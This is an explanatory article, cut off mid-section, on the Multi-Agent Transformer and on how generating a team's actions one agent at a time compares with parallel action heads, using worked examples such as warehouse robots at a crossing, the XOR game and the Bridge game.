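# The Multi-Agent Transformer and sequential generation of joint actions in cooperative teams

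## What is a joint action, and what does a sequence model generate?

The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) is a neural network that chooses the actions of a whole team, one agent after another, so that each choice can depend on the ones before it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for teams that share a single reward. MAT belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error how to act in a common environment. An agent can be a robot, a unit in a video game or one motor of a larger machine. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) lists self-driving cars, drones, network routing and energy distribution among real-world multi-agent problems.

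A joint action is the list of actions, one per agent, that the team produces at each time step. The usual neural policy computes all the entries in parallel. MAT generates them one by one, much as a language model generates a sentence, but the environment still receives the whole list at once.

### Three robots at a crossing

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues released a simulated warehouse in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). Its robots move on a grid, fetching requested shelves and carrying them to workstations. A robot can drive forward, turn left or right, load or unload a shelf, or do nothing. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an unloaded robot can pass beneath the shelves, but a loaded one has to keep to the corridors. Loaded robots therefore meet at crossings. If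 a robot's way is blocked, its move is cancelled and it stays in its cell. *Coordination Matters* (2026) counts these cancelled moves to measure lost progress.

Suppose that three loaded robots stand to the west, north and east of a crossing, all facing it, and all need to leave by the corridor to the south. Some simplifications keep the arithmetic short. Only two actions matter, driving forward and waiting. If two or more robots drive forward together, every move fails. A robot that drives forward alone gets through, is out of the way by the next time step, and earns the team one point. (The real simulator gives a reward only for a delivered shelf.)

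Researchers describe such a problem as a cooperative Markov game with n agents, here three. At each time step, agent i receives an observation oᵢ, and the list o = (o₁, …, oₙ) is the joint observation. Each agent picks an action aᵢ, and the list a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action. The environment returns one reward R(o, a) for the whole team and produces a new joint observation, with probabilities that depend on o and a. Many papers add a hidden state s that each agent observes only in part, and call the result a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process).

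Each warehouse robot observes the 3×3 block of cells around itself. At the crossing, the north robot's block includes both other robots. The west and east robots each observe the north robot but not each other, because they are two cells apart. The joint observation therefore contains everything relevant, while the west and east robots each have only part of it.

The team's aim is to maximise its expected discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones scaled down:

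R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a team that sends one robot through at each of the first three time steps earns a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the robots block one another at the first step and then send one through at each of the next three, the return drops to 2.44.

### Policy, value and advantage

A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each situation. A joint policy π(a | o) does so for whole joint actions. Three quantities measure how good a policy and its actions are:

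- The value V(o) is the expected return from joint observation o onwards if the team follows its policy.
- The action value Q(o, a) is the expected return if the team takes the joint action a now and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage A(o, a) = Q(o, a) − V(o) is how much better the joint action is than the policy's average behaviour in the same situation.

If we ignore future rewards (γ = 0) and each robot drives forward with probability 1/3, independently of the others, the chance that exactly one drives is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/9, so V is about 0.44. The joint action "west drives, the others wait" has Q = 1 and an advantage of about +0.56. If west and north both drive, Q is 0 and the advantage is about −0.44.

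In practice nobody knows V exactly, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate it. The training program then estimates advantages from what happened. The simplest estimate is the reward received, plus γ times the critic's value for the next situation, minus its value for the current one. This estimate still leaves a difficulty specific to teams, called the credit assignment problem. The robots share one reward, so a reward of zero at the crossing does not show which of them should have waited.

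### How PPO limits an update

Policy-gradient methods adjust the network so that actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. Large steps can ruin a policy, because the data come from the old policy and describe the new one less and less well. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deals with this through the ratio r between an action's new and old probability. For each recorded action it maximises

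min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" cuts r off at the ends of the interval and ε is typically 0.2. Take the west robot, which drove forward alone with old probability 1/3 and advantage 0.56. If training raises the probability to 1/2, r is 1.5. The unclipped term would be 0.83, but the clipped one is 1.2 × 0.56 = 0.67, and the minimum picks the smaller. Once the probability passes 0.4, then, this sample offers no reason to raise it further. With a negative advantage the cut-off is at r = 0.8, and the objective stops rewarding further decreases.

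Clipping reduces the incentive to move the ratio outside the interval, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the ratio can still leave it, for instance because other samples change the same network parameters. Clipping is still useful. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1.

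### Two ways to build a joint policy

A network could in principle have one output for every joint action. With five actions per robot, three robots have 125 joint actions and ten robots have almost ten million, so designers split the joint policy into one piece per agent.

Parallel action heads multiply separate probabilities:

π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o) × π₂(a₂ | o) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o)

Each factor depends only on the observations. Once the observations are fixed, the agents' random choices are independent. The probabilities of the actions can differ between agents and situations, but the action one agent draws does not affect what another draws.

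A sequential policy uses the chain rule of probability:

π(a | o) = π₁(a₁ | o) × π₂(a₂ | o, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | o, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here every factor also depends on the actions already chosen. By the chain rule, any probability distribution over joint actions can be factorised exactly in this way, whatever the order of the agents. A trained network only approximates the factors.

Suppose the robots at the crossing decide in the order west, north, east. West drives forward with probability 1/3. If west waits, north drives with probability 1/2; if west drives, north waits. East drives if both others wait, and waits otherwise. Each robot still drives with probability 1/3, as under the parallel policy above, but now exactly one robot drives each time.

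| Robots driving forward | Reward | Probability, parallel heads | Probability, sequential policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Exactly one | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Two | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

If all three parallel heads use the same probability of driving, one third is the best value, so tuning it does not help. Parallel heads can still earn the full reward by treating the robots differently, for example if west always drives and the others always wait. But they cannot randomly vary which robot drives without risking a blocked crossing or an idle one. How much that matters depends on the task, and researchers usually isolate the issue in a smaller problem, the two-agent XOR game.

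### The sequence runs over agents, not over time

The robots still act simultaneously when the chain rule is used to generate their actions. The controller computes west's action, then north's, then east's, and sends all three commands together. Wen and colleagues define the underlying game with simultaneous actions, and the sequence exists only inside the policy. North's action can therefore depend on the command west is about to receive, but not on what happens when west carries it out. If west's wheels slip, north's command for that time step is already fixed, and the slip shows up only in the next joint observation.

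This separates MAT from a better-known way of using sequence models for control. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) arranges an agent's history as a sequence of triples, one per time step, each containing the return still to be earned, the state and the action. The model takes a desired return as a kind of prompt and outputs the next action. After the environment responds, the program subtracts the reward from the desired return and adds another triple to the sequence. *Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* also models sequences of states, actions and rewards.

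The environment responds after each action in Decision Transformer, but only after every n actions in MAT, which then starts a new list. Over 100 time steps, MAT generates 300 actions for the three robots, and the environment responds 100 times. Chen and colleagues trained Decision Transformer on recorded data, whereas MAT in its original form learns from its own trials, with a PPO objective.

### Attention, the causal mask, encoder and decoder

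Both models rest on the Transformer, a network for sequences that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for machine translation. Its central operation is attention, which lets each item in a sequence draw information from the others. Learned matrices turn every item, say one robot's observation, into three vectors: a query, a key and a value. (This "value" is just a vector of features and has nothing to do with V.) To update north's item, the network

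1. multiplies north's query with the key of every item, which gives one score per item;
2. divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the length of the key vectors, to keep them in a range where learning works;
3. applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one;
4. adds up the value vectors with those weights.

For all items at once, with the vectors stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this is

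Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The weights depend on the content of the items, so a trained network can give the east robot a large weight when that robot is at the same crossing and a small one when it is three aisles away.

A sequential policy must not use actions that have not been generated yet. The causal mask prevents this by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. If three items have equal scores, each has a weight of 1/3; with the last one masked, the remaining two have 1/2 each. In Decision Transformer the mask hides the future, whereas in a sequence over agents it hides the choices of agents later in the decision order, even though all the actions belong to the same time step.

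The original Transformer has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input sequence into a sequence of vectors. It uses no causal mask, so each vector can reflect the whole input. The decoder then produces the output one item at a time. At each step, it applies masked attention to the items it has already produced, then attends to the encoder's vectors. A translation model might take in an English sentence and produce a German one, while MAT takes in the joint observation and produces the joint action.

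### Central and decentralised execution

Under central execution, one controller receives all observations and sends every agent its action while the system runs. If execution is decentralised, each agent acts on its own observation, so the joint policy is a product of factors πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ). Each factor is often also conditioned on the agent's own past observations and actions. The west robot would then have to decide without any information about the east robot.

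Decentralised execution still allows shared information during training. Training often takes place in a simulator, where the full state is available, and the critic is used only during training. The critic can therefore use information about the whole team, while each policy uses only local observations. This arrangement is called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE).

This distinction is separate from the one between parallel and sequential policies. Parallel heads suit decentralised execution, but a central controller with every observation can also use them, and their random choices are still independent there. A sequential policy in the form above needs the joint observation and the earlier agents' actions, so it requires a central controller, or at least communication within each time step. In *FACMAC*, Peng, Rashid and colleagues (2020) give a reason to avoid such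 dependence even inside a single robot: its parts should keep working when the channels between them fail.

### Methods and benchmarks

Three other methods serve as the usual points of comparison.

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) studies MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. MAPPO has parallel action heads and a critic that uses team-wide information during training. The agents normally share one set of network parameters. In most tests, this simple method matched or beat more specialised ones.

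*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents HAPPO, which gives each agent its own policy and updates them one after another, with each update taking the previous ones into account. Only the training is sequential, because when the team acts, its joint policy is still a product of the agents' separate action probabilities.

QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) learns a value for each agent's own actions and combines these into a team value that never falls when one agent's value rises, so each agent can take its own highest-valued action. QMIX cannot exactly represent tasks, such as the crossing, in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same time step.

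Most of the experiments use a handful of benchmarks:

- SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge of Samvelyan and colleagues, consists of 14 small battles in which one agent controls each unit, and the score is the share of battles won.
- Multi-Agent MuJoCo, from Peng and colleagues, divides the joints of one simulated robot among several agents, which have to make it move together.
- *Google Research Football* (2019) presents a football simulator with 3D physics and a set of practice scenarios of increasing difficulty.
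- Robotic Warehouse (RWARE) is the simulator behind the crossing example, and Papoudakis and colleagues tested it with two to four robots.

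## What is gained when each agent sees the earlier agents' choices?

At the crossing, three joint actions were equally good, one for each robot that might go first. The smallest problem of this kind is the XOR game, which has two agents, two actions and a single time step. The team gets a reward of 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) used the game to work out what parallel and sequential policies can represent, then trained both kinds on larger tasks.

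### The XOR game

Suppose first that both agents use one and the same policy, which picks action 1 with probability α and action 2 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability that the actions differ:

α(1 − α) + (1 − α)α = 2α(1 − α)

If two agents follow the same policy and choose independently, the probability that they pick different actions is highest when each picks action 1 with probability α = 1/2, and it is then 0.5. More training cannot raise it further, because nothing distinguishes the agent that should pick action 1 from the one that should pick action 2.

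Suppose instead that each agent has its own policy, and that the first picks action 1 with probability p and the second with probability q. Their actions match with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The team earns the full reward only if both terms are zero, which requires p = 1, q = 0 or p = 0, q = 1. Separate policies can therefore earn the full reward only if both are deterministic, in which case the team uses just one of the two solutions. Fu and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training can find an optimal pair. Which pair it finds can depend heavily on the policies' starting values.

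Under a sequential policy, the first agent can flip a fair coin to choose its action, and the second can take whichever action is left. The team earns a reward of 1 every time and uses each solution half of the time. With a biased coin, it can mix the two solutions in any other proportion.

| Policy | Best expected reward | Solutions used at that reward |
|---|---|---|
| One shared policy, parallel | 0.5 | Both, but half of the attempts fail |
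| Separate policies, parallel | 1 | One |
| Sequential policy | 1 | One or both, in any proportion |

The poor result in the first row occurs only when the agents are interchangeable. Giving each agent its own network avoids the problem, as does giving a shared network the agent's number as an extra input. In many tasks the agents' observations differ anyway.

QMIX and similar value-based methods have the same difficulty here as at the crossing. If the first agent's value is higher for action 1, the joint action (2, 1) cannot count as optimal, although it earns 1. If each agent's two values are equal, all four joint actions rank equally. Fu and colleagues conclude that no method of this type can represent the payoffs exactly. Such methods can still play the game. When Fu and colleagues let three of them collect their own data, all three learned a value close to 1 for one of the correct joint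 actions.

Parallel heads are limited here because they draw their actions independently, which simultaneous choice does not require. Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* that two agents acting at the same moment reproduce the even mixture exactly if both receive the same random bit and each has a fixed response to it. Without the bit, agents that choose each action half of the time earn 0.5. Sequential generation is therefore one of several ways to link the agents' choices.

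### Many agents, many solutions

Fu and colleagues extend the XOR game to n agents with n actions each. In this permutation game, the team earns a reward of 1 only if all the actions are different. With four agents, 4! = 24 of the 4⁴ = 256 joint actions succeed, so agents choosing at random succeed 9.4% of the time.

A sequential policy can cover all the solutions evenly. The i-th agent picks uniformly among the n − i + 1 actions that nobody has taken yet, so with four agents each successful joint action has probability

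1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/24

(The published proof gives 1/(n − i) as the probability of each unused action. That must be a slip, since the first of four agents would then assign 1/3 to each of four actions.)

Fu and colleagues measure variety by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the team's possible joint actions. Entropy is zero for a team that always does the same thing and log k for one that chooses evenly among k possibilities. The sequential policy that chooses evenly among the 24 permutations has entropy log 24, about 3.18, while any optimal parallel policy has entropy 0. This is because, once three agents' actions are fixed, only one action by the fourth completes the permutation. In a parallel policy each agent chooses independently, so if any agent ever uses two different actions, the team sometimes fails.

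Training confirmed this. Fu and colleagues recorded 1,000 games of a trained policy of each type. The sequential policy used all 24 solutions, while the separate parallel policies used only one.

Learning several solutions is useful when something outside the policy determines part of the joint action. If a person replaces the first agent in the XOR game, a sequential second agent that has learned both solutions can respond correctly to either choice, whereas one trained for a fixed pair of actions is right only if the person happens to play the expected action. Fu and colleagues mention human interaction, adaptation and exploration as uses of such policies.

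In longer tasks, parallel policies can also sometimes cover more than one solution. *TeamFlowRL* (2026) reports an experiment in which three agents must cover three landmarks, a permutation game spread over space and time. Each agent has a flow policy, a network that turns random noise into an action and can represent several distinct alternatives. From one fixed starting scene, the team covered all landmarks in 63 of 64 runs, but used only two of the six possible assignments of agents to landmarks, one 35 times and the other 28 times. A team with simpler Gaussian policies also succeeded in 63 runs, but always with the same assignment. The flow policies could probably succeed with more than one assignment because agents can respond to one another's first movements at later time steps, which they can't do in a one-step game.

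### The best achievable reward stays the same

Given the full joint observation, a sequential policy cannot achieve a higher expected return than the best policy with parallel heads, provided that the heads can tell the agents apart. The expected return of any joint policy from joint observation o, however its actions are correlated, is a weighted average of the action values Q(o, a), so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The team therefore loses nothing by always taking a joint action a* with the highest value. Parallel heads can do this by having head 1 output the first entry of a* with probability one, head 2 the second entry, and so on.

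Zolfimoselo, Geroliminis and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Trajectory Rewards*, write out this proof for teams whose reward depends on the whole history. They treat the joint state and history as the state of a single decision-maker and work backwards from the last time step. At each step the expected return is linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so some single joint action attains the maximum. They conclude that allowing correlated actions does not raise the optimal reward. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) gives a related example in which a joint policy with dependent actions has the same expected return as one with independent actions.

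Some published arguments for linked actions overlook this. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, consider five drones of which exactly two must climb. If every drone climbs with probability 2/5, the chance of exactly two is

10 × 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.3456

and they infer that independent policies fail nearly 65% of the time even at their best. But the calculation gives every drone the same probability. If drones 1 and 2 always climb and the others never do, the team succeeds every time, with independent policies.

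Gupta and colleagues concede in their appendix that independent policies are at no disadvantage in a two-agent game where the actions have to match. To create a disadvantage, they add a hidden state that neither agent observes and require both actions to equal it. Independent policies then earn at most 0.5, but so does any other policy that cannot observe the state, including a sequential one. The limit therefore comes from missing information, and the example gives little evidence about independence.

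The equality concerns the best policy each design can represent, and training may not find it.

### Getting unstuck during training

A policy has to vary its actions while it learns, but varying them independently is inefficient when the actions have to fit together. If a parallel team has found one solution of the four-player permutation game and a single agent changes its action, that agent duplicates a teammate's action and the team gets no reward. At least two agents have to make matching changes at the same time step to reach another solution. If each agent departs from its usual action one time in ten and then chooses evenly among the other three, the team repeats its old solution 66% of the time, fails 34% of the time, and reaches a different solution only about 0.6% of the time. A sequential policy that has learned to avoid duplicates can move between solutions without failing, but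 an untrained one explores with no more coordination than a parallel policy.

Separate policies can also settle on a mediocre solution. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) gives an example with three agents that each choose action 0 or 1. The joint action (1, 1, 1) earns 1.2 and (0, 0, 0) earns 2. No agent gains by switching alone from (1, 1, 1), so a team that improves one independent policy at a time can stay there. The team can escape if agent 2 sees agent 1's action, agent 3 sees agent 2's, and both have learned to copy. When agent 1 tries action 0, the others follow and the reward rises to 2, which gives agent 1 a reason to switch.

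Agent 3 does not need to see agent 1's action here, so a few links can be enough if they are the right ones. If agent 2 sees both neighbours but neither of them sees anyone, the team can still be stuck at (1, 1, 1).

The benefit of choosing in sequence also depends on later agents already responding well to earlier choices. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) describes how MAT might fail in a two-agent game with actions A and B. The team earns 100 if both choose B and 1 if both choose A. It loses 100 if the first agent picks B and the second picks A, and earns 0 if the first picks A and the second picks B. Early in training, the second agent may well respond to B with A. MAT's update then lowers the probability of both choices, even though the first agent's B was correct. As the first agent shifts to A, the second gets fewer chances to learn to respond to B with B. Zhao and colleagues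 argue this from the payoffs and do not measure how often it happens.

There is little direct evidence that sequential generation improves exploration. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the limited expressiveness of standard policies as a key obstacle to exploration in teams, but it addresses this by giving each agent a more expressive distribution over its own actions, without conditioning any agent on another's choice.

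### When agents see only their own part

The equality of best rewards no longer holds when no agent has the full joint observation, because an earlier agent's action can then carry information about what that agent observed.

In a small example, two agents each receive a private random number between 0 and 1, and the team succeeds if the agent with the larger number acts and the other waits. If they choose independently, they succeed at most 1/2 of the time, for example by each acting when its own number exceeds 0.5. If the second agent instead sees the first one's choice and does the opposite, the team succeeds 3/4 of the time. The first agent still acts when its number exceeds 0.5. When it acts, its number averages 0.75, so the second agent's number is smaller with probability 0.75. The case where it waits is symmetrical. A controller that saw both numbers would always succeed.

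Gupta and colleagues tested a larger version with six agents, in which only the two with the highest private signals should act. Appointing two agents in advance does not help here, because they are the right pair only one time in fifteen. If each agent acts when its signal is above 2/3, the team succeeds 33% of the time. The comparison methods reached between 23% and 45%, and Gupta and colleagues' own method reached 95.7%. In their method, the agents exchange learned messages about their available actions and then choose in parallel rather than in sequence. The result shows how much sharing information can help, but a sequence of actions transmits much less information, and only from earlier agents to later ones.

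When agents lack memory, correlating their choices can help even if the correlation carries no information. Suppose the environment has two states, and both agents should choose A in one and B in the other. A correct pair earns R and moves the environment to the other state, while any other pair earns −R. The agents cannot tell the states apart and remember nothing. If each agent flips its own coin to choose, they pick the correct pair a quarter of the time and average −R/2 per step. If they share one coin, they are right half of the time and average 0. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) uses a similar problem, in which independent policies also earn −R/2, to prove that increasing R can make the gap between independent and correlated policies arbitrarily large.

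Whether a sequential policy has these advantages depends on its inputs. In Fu and colleagues' version, each agent receives its own observation plus the earlier actions, so those actions can give it new information. MAT's decoder uses the joint observation, so an earlier action adds only the outcome of that agent's random draw.

### The Bridge game

To test the theory over many time steps, Fu and colleagues built a small grid world called Bridge. Two agents start at opposite corners, and each has to cross a bridge to reach the other's starting cell. A cell holds only one agent and two agents cannot swap places, so one has to step aside while the other crosses. At every time step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal. If both enter the bridge, they block each other and the penalties accumulate. Mirrored observations make the map look the same from both sides,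 so the agents are as interchangeable as in the XOR game.

| Method, all with parallel choice | Average reward, three runs |
|---|---|
| QPLEX, a more expressive relative of QMIX | −1.48 |
| QMIX | −1.18 |
| Shared policy | −0.64 |
| Shared policy with the agent's number as input | −0.48 |
| Separate policies | −0.48 |

The best possible reward is −0.48, so parallel policies solve the game completely once they can distinguish the agents, as expected from the argument above. Fu and colleagues illustrate a solution for separate policies in which the same agent always crosses first.

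The sequential policy differs in how many solutions it knows. Fu and colleagues measured policy entropy at the moment when the agents stand at the two ends of the bridge. They also removed three training techniques one at a time:

| Policy | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parallel policies | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Sequential, all techniques | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Sequential without multi-step optimisation | 0.02 | 0.01 |
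| Sequential without randomised order | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Sequential without attention | 0.60 | 0.44 |

An even choice between two options has entropy log 2, or about 0.69, so a value of 0.74 fits a policy that lets either agent cross first, with a little extra randomness. This matches the recorded behaviour, in which the first agent in the decision order either enters the bridge or moves aside, and the second does the opposite.

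Multi-step optimisation changes which probabilities the gradient acts on. Ordinary training adjusts the probability of the complete joint action. Fu and colleagues also adjust the probability of every partial list, meaning the first agent's action alone, the first two actions together, and so on, all with the same return R. The gradient becomes

E[ R · Σⱼ Σᵢ≤ⱼ ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) ]

With n agents, the first agent's term appears n times in this sum and the last agent's term appears only once, so earlier choices get more weight. Without the technique, the policy collapsed to a single solution.

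During training, the program draws a new random decision order at every time step, which keeps the network from fitting just one order. Attention lets the network take in any number of earlier actions, so all agents can share one set of parameters.

Fu and colleagues call all three techniques critical. The figures support this most strongly for multi-step optimisation. Removing either of the other two leaves the average entropy high, but the large standard deviations suggest that some runs kept both solutions and others did not.

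PPO implementations often add a small bonus for entropy. Fu and colleagues gave this bonus a weight of 0.05 for the sequential policy and 0.01 for the rest, which complicates the comparison with separate policies. The larger bonus probably contributed to the variety, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because an independent policy that randomised over who crosses first would sometimes block the bridge and lose reward.

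### New tactics in StarCraft and football

In SMAC and Google Research Football, nobody can list all the good solutions, so Fu and colleagues watched recordings of the trained teams. They describe three tactics that the sequential policy found but their parallel policies never did.

- Two marines face one enemy, which by default moves towards whoever attacks it. The marines stand still and take turns shooting, never both at once. The enemy turns back and forth between them until it dies, without getting close to either. Marines with parallel policies keep moving to stay at a safe distance.
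- Three units face five enemies. The units spread out to different corners of the map, so that each deals with only one or two enemies. Units with parallel policies do not spread out in this way.
- Three attackers play against one defender and a goalkeeper. They pass the ball from outside the penalty area to the right side and then into the box, and score from there. Under parallel policies the player with the ball takes a long shot.

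The sequential teams won a median of 100% of their games in both battles and 92.7% in the football scenario. Their tactics were different but not clearly more successful, since a shared parallel policy with agent numbers did about as well in the second battle and in the football scenario. Parallel heads may also be able to represent these tactics. For example, the two marines could take turns by following a fixed schedule if both can keep track of the time. The evidence also comes from a few hand-picked scenarios, and Fu and colleagues say that distinct strategies are hard to spot by eye in these games.

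The passing play appeared again in a second experiment, in which Fu and colleagues added the other agents' actions as inputs to each HAPPO policy and trained the agents in the order in which they chose their actions. In the three-against-one scenario, plain HAPPO learned a simple pass and shot, while the extended version passed the ball around all three players. The researchers saw no clear difference in behaviour in two harder scenarios, a difficult counter-attack and a corner kick.

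Training for variety takes longer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that with their additional techniques, the sequential policy converges more slowly than separate policies, particularly in games with many agents. They recommend separate or numbered parallel policies for the highest reward and fastest convergence, and this form of sequential training when the final reward is not the only goal.

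## How does the Multi-Agent Transformer produce and learn a joint action?

MAT's encoder reads the joint observation, and its decoder turns the result into actions, one agent at a time.

Wen and colleagues describe the design in their paper, and their research group published the code as PKU-MARL's *Multi-Agent Transformer*. OpenRL (2023), an open-source reinforcement-learning library, contains an adapted version. Its code shows several details that are hard to work out from the paper's equations, though it may differ from the original in places.

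### The encoder mixes the observations

In the earlier example, the three loaded robots at the crossing decide in the order west, north, east. MAT receives each robot's observation as a list of numbers. A small input network, shared by all agents, turns each list into a vector of fixed length. In the StarCraft experiments the length is 64, so with that setting the encoder would receive three vectors of 64 numbers, one for each robot.

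These vectors pass through one or more encoder blocks, each with two operations:

1. Unmasked self-attention lets every vector draw information from all the others.
2. A two-layer network then processes each vector separately.

After each operation, the block adds the operation's input to its output and rescales the sum. This addition, called a residual connection, keeps the training signal from fading in networks with many layers.

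The results are the encoded observations ô₁, ô₂ and ô₃. West and east cannot observe each other at the crossing, but after self-attention, west's vector ô₁ can contain information about east.

A small output network turns each encoded observation into a value, which estimates the return the whole team will earn, so MAT's encoder also serves as its critic. All n values estimate the same quantity because the agents share one reward and each encoded observation can draw on the full joint observation. In practice the values differ slightly because the network is imperfect.

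### How the network tells the agents apart

Attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs, so language models usually add a position code to each word. In *MAT Rebuttal*, a set of replies to the paper's reviewers, Wen and colleagues explain that they dropped position codes after early experiments suggested that these mattered little. Instead, they attach an agent number to each observation, written as a list with a single 1: (1, 0, 0) for west, (0, 1, 0) for north and (0, 0, 1) for east. They gave the comparison methods the same numbers and report that the numbers were important in teams whose members differ.

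Without agent numbers, two agents with identical observations would get identical encodings. Fu and colleagues showed that a shared parallel policy cannot solve the XOR game in that situation. MAT still could solve it, because the second agent receives the first agent's action and can respond to it.

### The decoder links each choice to the earlier ones

The decoder reads a list of actions shifted by one place. The first slot holds a start symbol, the second holds west's action and the third holds north's. The output at each slot gives the action probabilities for the agent that decides next, so the three outputs are for west, north and east, in that order. The list omits east's action because no agent decides after east.

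Each decoder block begins with masked self-attention over this list. The mask is a triangle, with 1 for the items an agent's slot may use and 0 for those it may not:

| Agent deciding | Start symbol | West's action | North's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| North | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| East | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The block then applies attention between the actions and the encoded observations. In OpenRL's code, the deciding agent's encoded observation supplies the query, and the actions supply the keys and values. In a translation model, by contrast, the sentence under construction supplies the queries, and the encoded source sentence supplies the keys and values. When east decides in MAT, ô₃ determines how much weight the start symbol, west's action and north's action receive. The same triangular mask applies. The block adds the weighted result to ô₃ and passes the sum through a two-layer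 network. A final output network then produces one score per action.

With only one decoder block, this arrangement means that east's decision can depend on what west and north observed only if the encoder has already mixed that information into ô₃. It also means that the action vectors carry no label showing which agent took each action. The mask still provides enough information to distinguish "west drives, north waits" from the reverse, because west's action has been mixed only with the start symbol, while north's has been mixed with both earlier items. The network must learn to use this difference.

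In their replies to reviewers, Wen and colleagues report testing an encoder alone, a decoder alone, and a version with a recurrent network, which passes information along the list one item at a time. They conclude that the full encoder-decoder Transformer works better than all three. They say this is because recurrent networks lose information over long distances, whereas attention connects any two items directly. The list is short for a team of three, so this difference should matter more in large teams.

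### One decision at the crossing

Suppose a partly trained MAT controls the robots, with these invented probabilities of driving forward:

| Agent deciding | Earlier choices | Drives | Waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| West | None | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| North | West drives | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| North | West waits | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| East | One robot drives | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| East | Both wait | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A single decision could go as follows:

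1. The encoder processes the three observations once.
2. The decoder receives the start symbol and gives west a 0.60 probability of waiting. The program draws at random, and west waits.
3. The decoder receives the start symbol and "wait". It gives north a 0.70 probability of driving, and the draw selects "drive".
4. The decoder receives the start symbol, "wait" and "drive". It gives east a 0.95 probability of waiting, and the draw selects "wait".
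5. The controller sends all three commands to the robots together, and north drives through.

The probability of this joint action is the product of the three factors:

0.60 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.399

In the same way, west drives alone with probability 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.342, and east with probability 0.60 × 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.162. The three successful joint actions have a total probability of 0.903, so the team gets a robot through about nine times in ten.

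The encoder runs once per time step and the decoder once per agent, which is why generation takes longer as the team grows.

Random draws help the team explore during training. For testing, the program can instead take the most probable action at each step, but this does not always give the most probable joint action. For example, if north drove with probability 0.50 instead of 0.70 after west waits, the most probable joint action would be west driving alone, at 0.342. But west, which chooses first, would still be more likely to wait than to drive, so the program would pick "wait" for west and miss that joint action.

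### Discrete and continuous actions

When agents choose from a fixed set of actions, MAT represents each action as a list of zeros with a single 1. The list has one entry for each action and one for the start symbol. If the only actions are "drive" and "wait", the start symbol is (1, 0, 0), "drive" is (0, 1, 0) and "wait" is (0, 0, 1). A softmax turns the decoder's scores into probabilities.

When an action is impossible, the program gives it such a low score that its probability is practically zero. A destroyed StarCraft unit, for instance, can only take the "do nothing" action. It keeps its place in the list of units, so the list always has the same length.

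For continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the decoder outputs a mean for each number in the action, and the program draws from a normal distribution around it. A list of zeros replaces the start symbol. In OpenRL's version, the network learns one spread for each number in the action. All agents share these spreads, which do not depend on the situation.

For continuous actions, MAT's use of normal distributions limits the joint policies it can express. In a continuous XOR game, for example, one agent must choose about −1 and the other about +1, but either agent can take either value. The second agent can respond correctly to whatever the first one does. But the first agent's distribution has a single peak, so it cannot choose evenly between −1 and +1 without often choosing values near 0, which are wrong in either case. Discrete actions avoid this problem because a softmax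 can assign any set of probabilities to the options.

The sequence also links only different agents. If one agent controls two motors, the program draws the two torques independently around their means.

### The update needs one pass through the decoder

In each round of training, MAT runs the current policy to collect a batch of joint observations, joint actions and rewards, along with the probability of each chosen action. It then updates the network several times on this batch and discards it before the next round.

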